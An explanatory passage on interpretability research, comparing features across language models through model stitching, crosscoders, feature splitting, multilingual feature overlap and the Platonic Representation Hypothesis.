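Stitching avoids dictionaries altogether. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran the first part of one model, translated its residual stream into that of another, and let the second model finish. The translation is linear apart from a constant:

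h_large ≈ h_small × P + b

P is a table of numbers and b is a list of numbers. A second table and list translate in the other direction. Chen and colleagues trained both pairs to minimise the squared error on general internet text, with a penalty if translating an activation there and back changed it.

Stitching from the larger model to the smaller one is the informative way to test whether the larger model contains the smaller one's features. A linear map passes the larger model's activations to the smaller model's later layers. If the larger model represents everything those layers need in a form the map can extract, the stitched model should do as well as the smaller model does alone.

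| Models | Small alone | Large, then small | Large alone | Small, then large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 4.21 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 3.35 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

The smaller model did 8% to 17% worse with translated activations than with its own. Most of what it needs is therefore available in the larger model, but the translation did not recover all of it. The larger model might lack some features or store them in a form that a linear map cannot recover. The fitting method could also be responsible, because minimizing squared error favors directions that vary a lot over faint ones that matter for predictions. The two models in each of the three pairs differ in size, so the results do not show how large the gap would be between models of the same size trained from different seeds.

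When Chen and colleagues translated the smaller model's activations into the larger model's space and back, the loss rose by less than 1%. This is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems, because copying 512 numbers into a space of 768 can preserve all the information even if the larger model doesn't use the directions that hold it.

They also used the maps to apply a small model's entire autoencoder to a larger model. They translated the larger model's activation down, ran the autoencoder, and translated the result back up. This left up to 42% of the variance in the larger Gemma model unexplained. Some shortfall is unavoidable because the transferred latents can span only as many dimensions as the small model has, for example 512 of the 768 dimensions in Pythia 160M.

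The transferred dictionary was still a good starting point for training a new autoencoder on Pythia 160M, which reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than from a random start. The latents also moved less from their initial directions. Many of the smaller model's directions must therefore have had close counterparts in the larger one.

Some kinds of features carried over better than others. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to change their meaning but keep their structure. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" became "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a latent structural if it was active on every version, as a latent for the last comma in a list would be, and semantic otherwise. They then measured how similar each latent's estimated effect on the next token was before and after the transfer from GPT-2 small to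 GPT-2 medium.

Structural latents mostly transferred well, while semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mainly to represent more specific meanings, and keep much the same core for structure as smaller models.

The semantic latents that transferred badly come closest in this study to a counterexample to feature containment. But some of them may be artefacts of the small model's dictionary, and others may be too rare for the map to have learned their directions. An experiment on Gemma points to the second explanation. The researchers transferred directions that make a model answer in a particular language. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for more common ones.

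A feature can also recur in a larger model but be used differently there. One latent in GPT-2 small reduces the influence of a later attention head by directing that head's attention to the first token. After the transfer to GPT-2 medium, the latent still did this to one head, but Chen and colleagues also found it having the opposite effect, which they could not explain.

### One dictionary for several models

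A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models at once. Each latent has a separate direction for each model, and the lengths of these directions indicate which model uses it:

relative length = length in model 2 / (length in model 1 + length in model 2)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the latent, and a value near 0 or 1 means that only one does. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a measure of this kind to track features as a model trains.

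Crosscoders can overcount or undercount the features that two models share. A crosscoder might use two separate latents, one for each model, to describe a property that both models represent. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which compares models before and after alignment training, discourages this by reserving 6% of the latents as shared.

Choosing the active latents for both models together causes the opposite error. If the choice depends on the sum of each latent's strengths in the two models, the models will appear to use the same latents at the same time even if they would not have done so separately. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier method, SPARC, explained 63% of the variance in Gemma 3 when it chose the latents using four models together, but only 25% when it used Gemma alone.

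Ognev and colleagues trained a shared dictionary on four models of about one billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Half the time during training, they used a single randomly picked model to select the latents. When each model was used alone to select them, the dictionary explained 80% of the variance on average, compared with 83% for dictionaries trained on one model each. Most of the latents were used about equally by all four models. An ordinary crosscoder explained only 57% on the same models, so a poor dictionary could make models look more different than they are.

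Part of this agreement comes from the training, which rewarded latents that could reconstruct every model's activations. Explained variance is also a poor measure of rare features, because a feature that appears once in 100,000 tokens hardly affects it. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained one crosscoder on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had built from Qwen3. The two models differ in size, developer, design and training, so any of these differences could explain why a feature appears in only one of them. A crosscoder trained on two Pythia models of different sizes would come much closer to isolating the effect of size.

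### When one feature becomes three

If a broad feature in a small model seems to have become several narrow ones in a larger model, researchers have to rule out a larger dictionary as the cause before attributing the split to the model's growth. Enlarging the dictionary also splits broad features into narrower ones when the model stays the same.

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same one-layer transformer. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits, while the middle one had three and the largest had many more, a pattern called feature splitting. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters in base64 strings, one to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. Together they appeared to cover everything that had activated the smallest dictionary's single latent.

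When a broad feature splits into three latents in a larger dictionary, the dictionary still contains the feature, because the sum of the three latents tracks it. A search for a single best match could easily miss this. If a rare feature splits into three equally common parts that never overlap, its correlation with each part is about √(1/3), or 0.58. With ten parts, it is about 0.32. The correlation with their sum is 1 in both cases. A better test of containment is to predict the broad latent from combinations of the larger dictionary's latents and check the prediction on new text.

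Splitting can reveal distinctions already present in the model. In Bricken's example, the latent for digits predicted that another digit was unlikely to follow, since the tokenizer would usually have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The 512-latent dictionary for the same transformer was too small to show the distinction.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries merge similar ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes separately. A small dictionary might have six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination of color and shape, so that only one is active for a blue square. Training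 rewards having few active latents, so it favors the nine combinations even though the model may have only six features.

This kind of combination occurs in real dictionaries. A second autoencoder, trained on the latents of the first, broke a latent for Einstein down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Some new latents are neither splits nor combinations. Leask and colleagues added latents from larger dictionaries for GPT-2 small to smaller dictionaries for the same model. Some made the reconstruction worse because they repeated what was already there. Others improved it because they captured something the smaller dictionary had missed, so a dictionary can lack a feature that its model has.

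Researchers would need to vary both dictionary size and model size to separate their effects. If a small Pythia model's base64 latent also splits when its own dictionary grows, the split does not require a larger model. If the latent does not split at any dictionary size, but a larger model's latent splits in a dictionary of the same size, the larger model probably does make a finer distinction. Lan and colleagues used 32,768 latents for both Pythia models, which removes the most obvious difference. But if the larger model has more features, the same number of latents will describe them more coarsely.

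### Features shared between languages

Features may also merge as models grow. Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found largely the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, and separate features that tracked the language. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language.

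To see how general this is, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, along with their translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both languages by the number active in at least one. If 60 features are active in English and 60 in French, with 30 active in both, the overlap is 30/90, or 33%. They used unrelated paragraphs as the baseline.

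The overlap in features between languages was highest in the middle layers and low in the first and last layers. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages that do not share an alphabet. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

Suppose the smaller model has one feature for "large" in English text and another for "large" in French, while the larger model has a single feature for "large" and separate features for each language. No single feature in the larger model matches the English one, but the larger model still has the information, because its "large" and "English" features are both active exactly when the smaller model's feature would be. Feature containment therefore holds if combinations of features count, but functional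 containment may not. If the smaller model finds opposites with one mechanism per language and the larger model uses a shared one, the separate mechanisms may be gone.

The experiment does not show that such a merger took place, because it measures overlap between languages within each model and does not match features between the two models. It also covers only two models, and the result depends on their dictionaries, since a coarser dictionary could give English and French a shared latent where a finer one would give them separate latents.

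The mix of languages in training is another possible influence. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compares models trained with different proportions of English and reports that features shared across languages formed even when no language dominated the training text.

### Whether representations converge

Huh and colleagues proposed a broader claim in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as models become more capable, they converge on a common statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design, training data, or whether they process text or images.

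Much of the evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. Researchers run two models on the same inputs. For each input, they list the other inputs with the most similar activations in each model. If the two lists share many inputs, the models group the inputs in similar ways. This overlap increases with model size.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out two ways that size alone can raise similarity scores. The first is through width, because chance similarity depends on how wide the models are. The second is through depth, because researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Two models with 6 layers each have 36 pairs, while two with 36 layers each have 1,296. If the scores were independent random noise, the best of 36 would be about 2.1 standard deviations above the average,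 and the best of 1,296 about 3.3.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the inputs, which paired each activation in one model with an unrelated one in the other, and recalculating the scores. After the correction, measures of the overall geometry, including SVCCA, largely stopped rising with size. Larger models still agreed more on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that only local neighbourhoods converge.

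The correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating the best score over many layers can remove the rise in the global measures, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast may be between neighbours and distances instead of between local and global structure. The philosophical paper *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations, and that a stronger test would look at how models use their representations in tasks.

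Even complete agreement between such scores would not show that the larger model contains the smaller one's features, because the scores average over many inputs. Suppose the two models have identical activations, except that the larger one lacks a feature that is active on one input in 10,000. About 0.02% of pairs of inputs include an affected input, so at least 99.98% of the distances between inputs are the same in both models. Any measure based on average similarity would be close to its maximum, although the larger model might fail every problem that depends on the missing feature.

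The scores can also be low when the larger model retains every feature of the smaller one. Two models might both represent the language of a text and whether its tone is positive. If one represents language ten times more strongly than tone and the other does the reverse, a text's nearest neighbours will mostly share its language in the first model and its tone in the second. The two sets of neighbours would have few texts in common, but a linear map could recover both features from either model.
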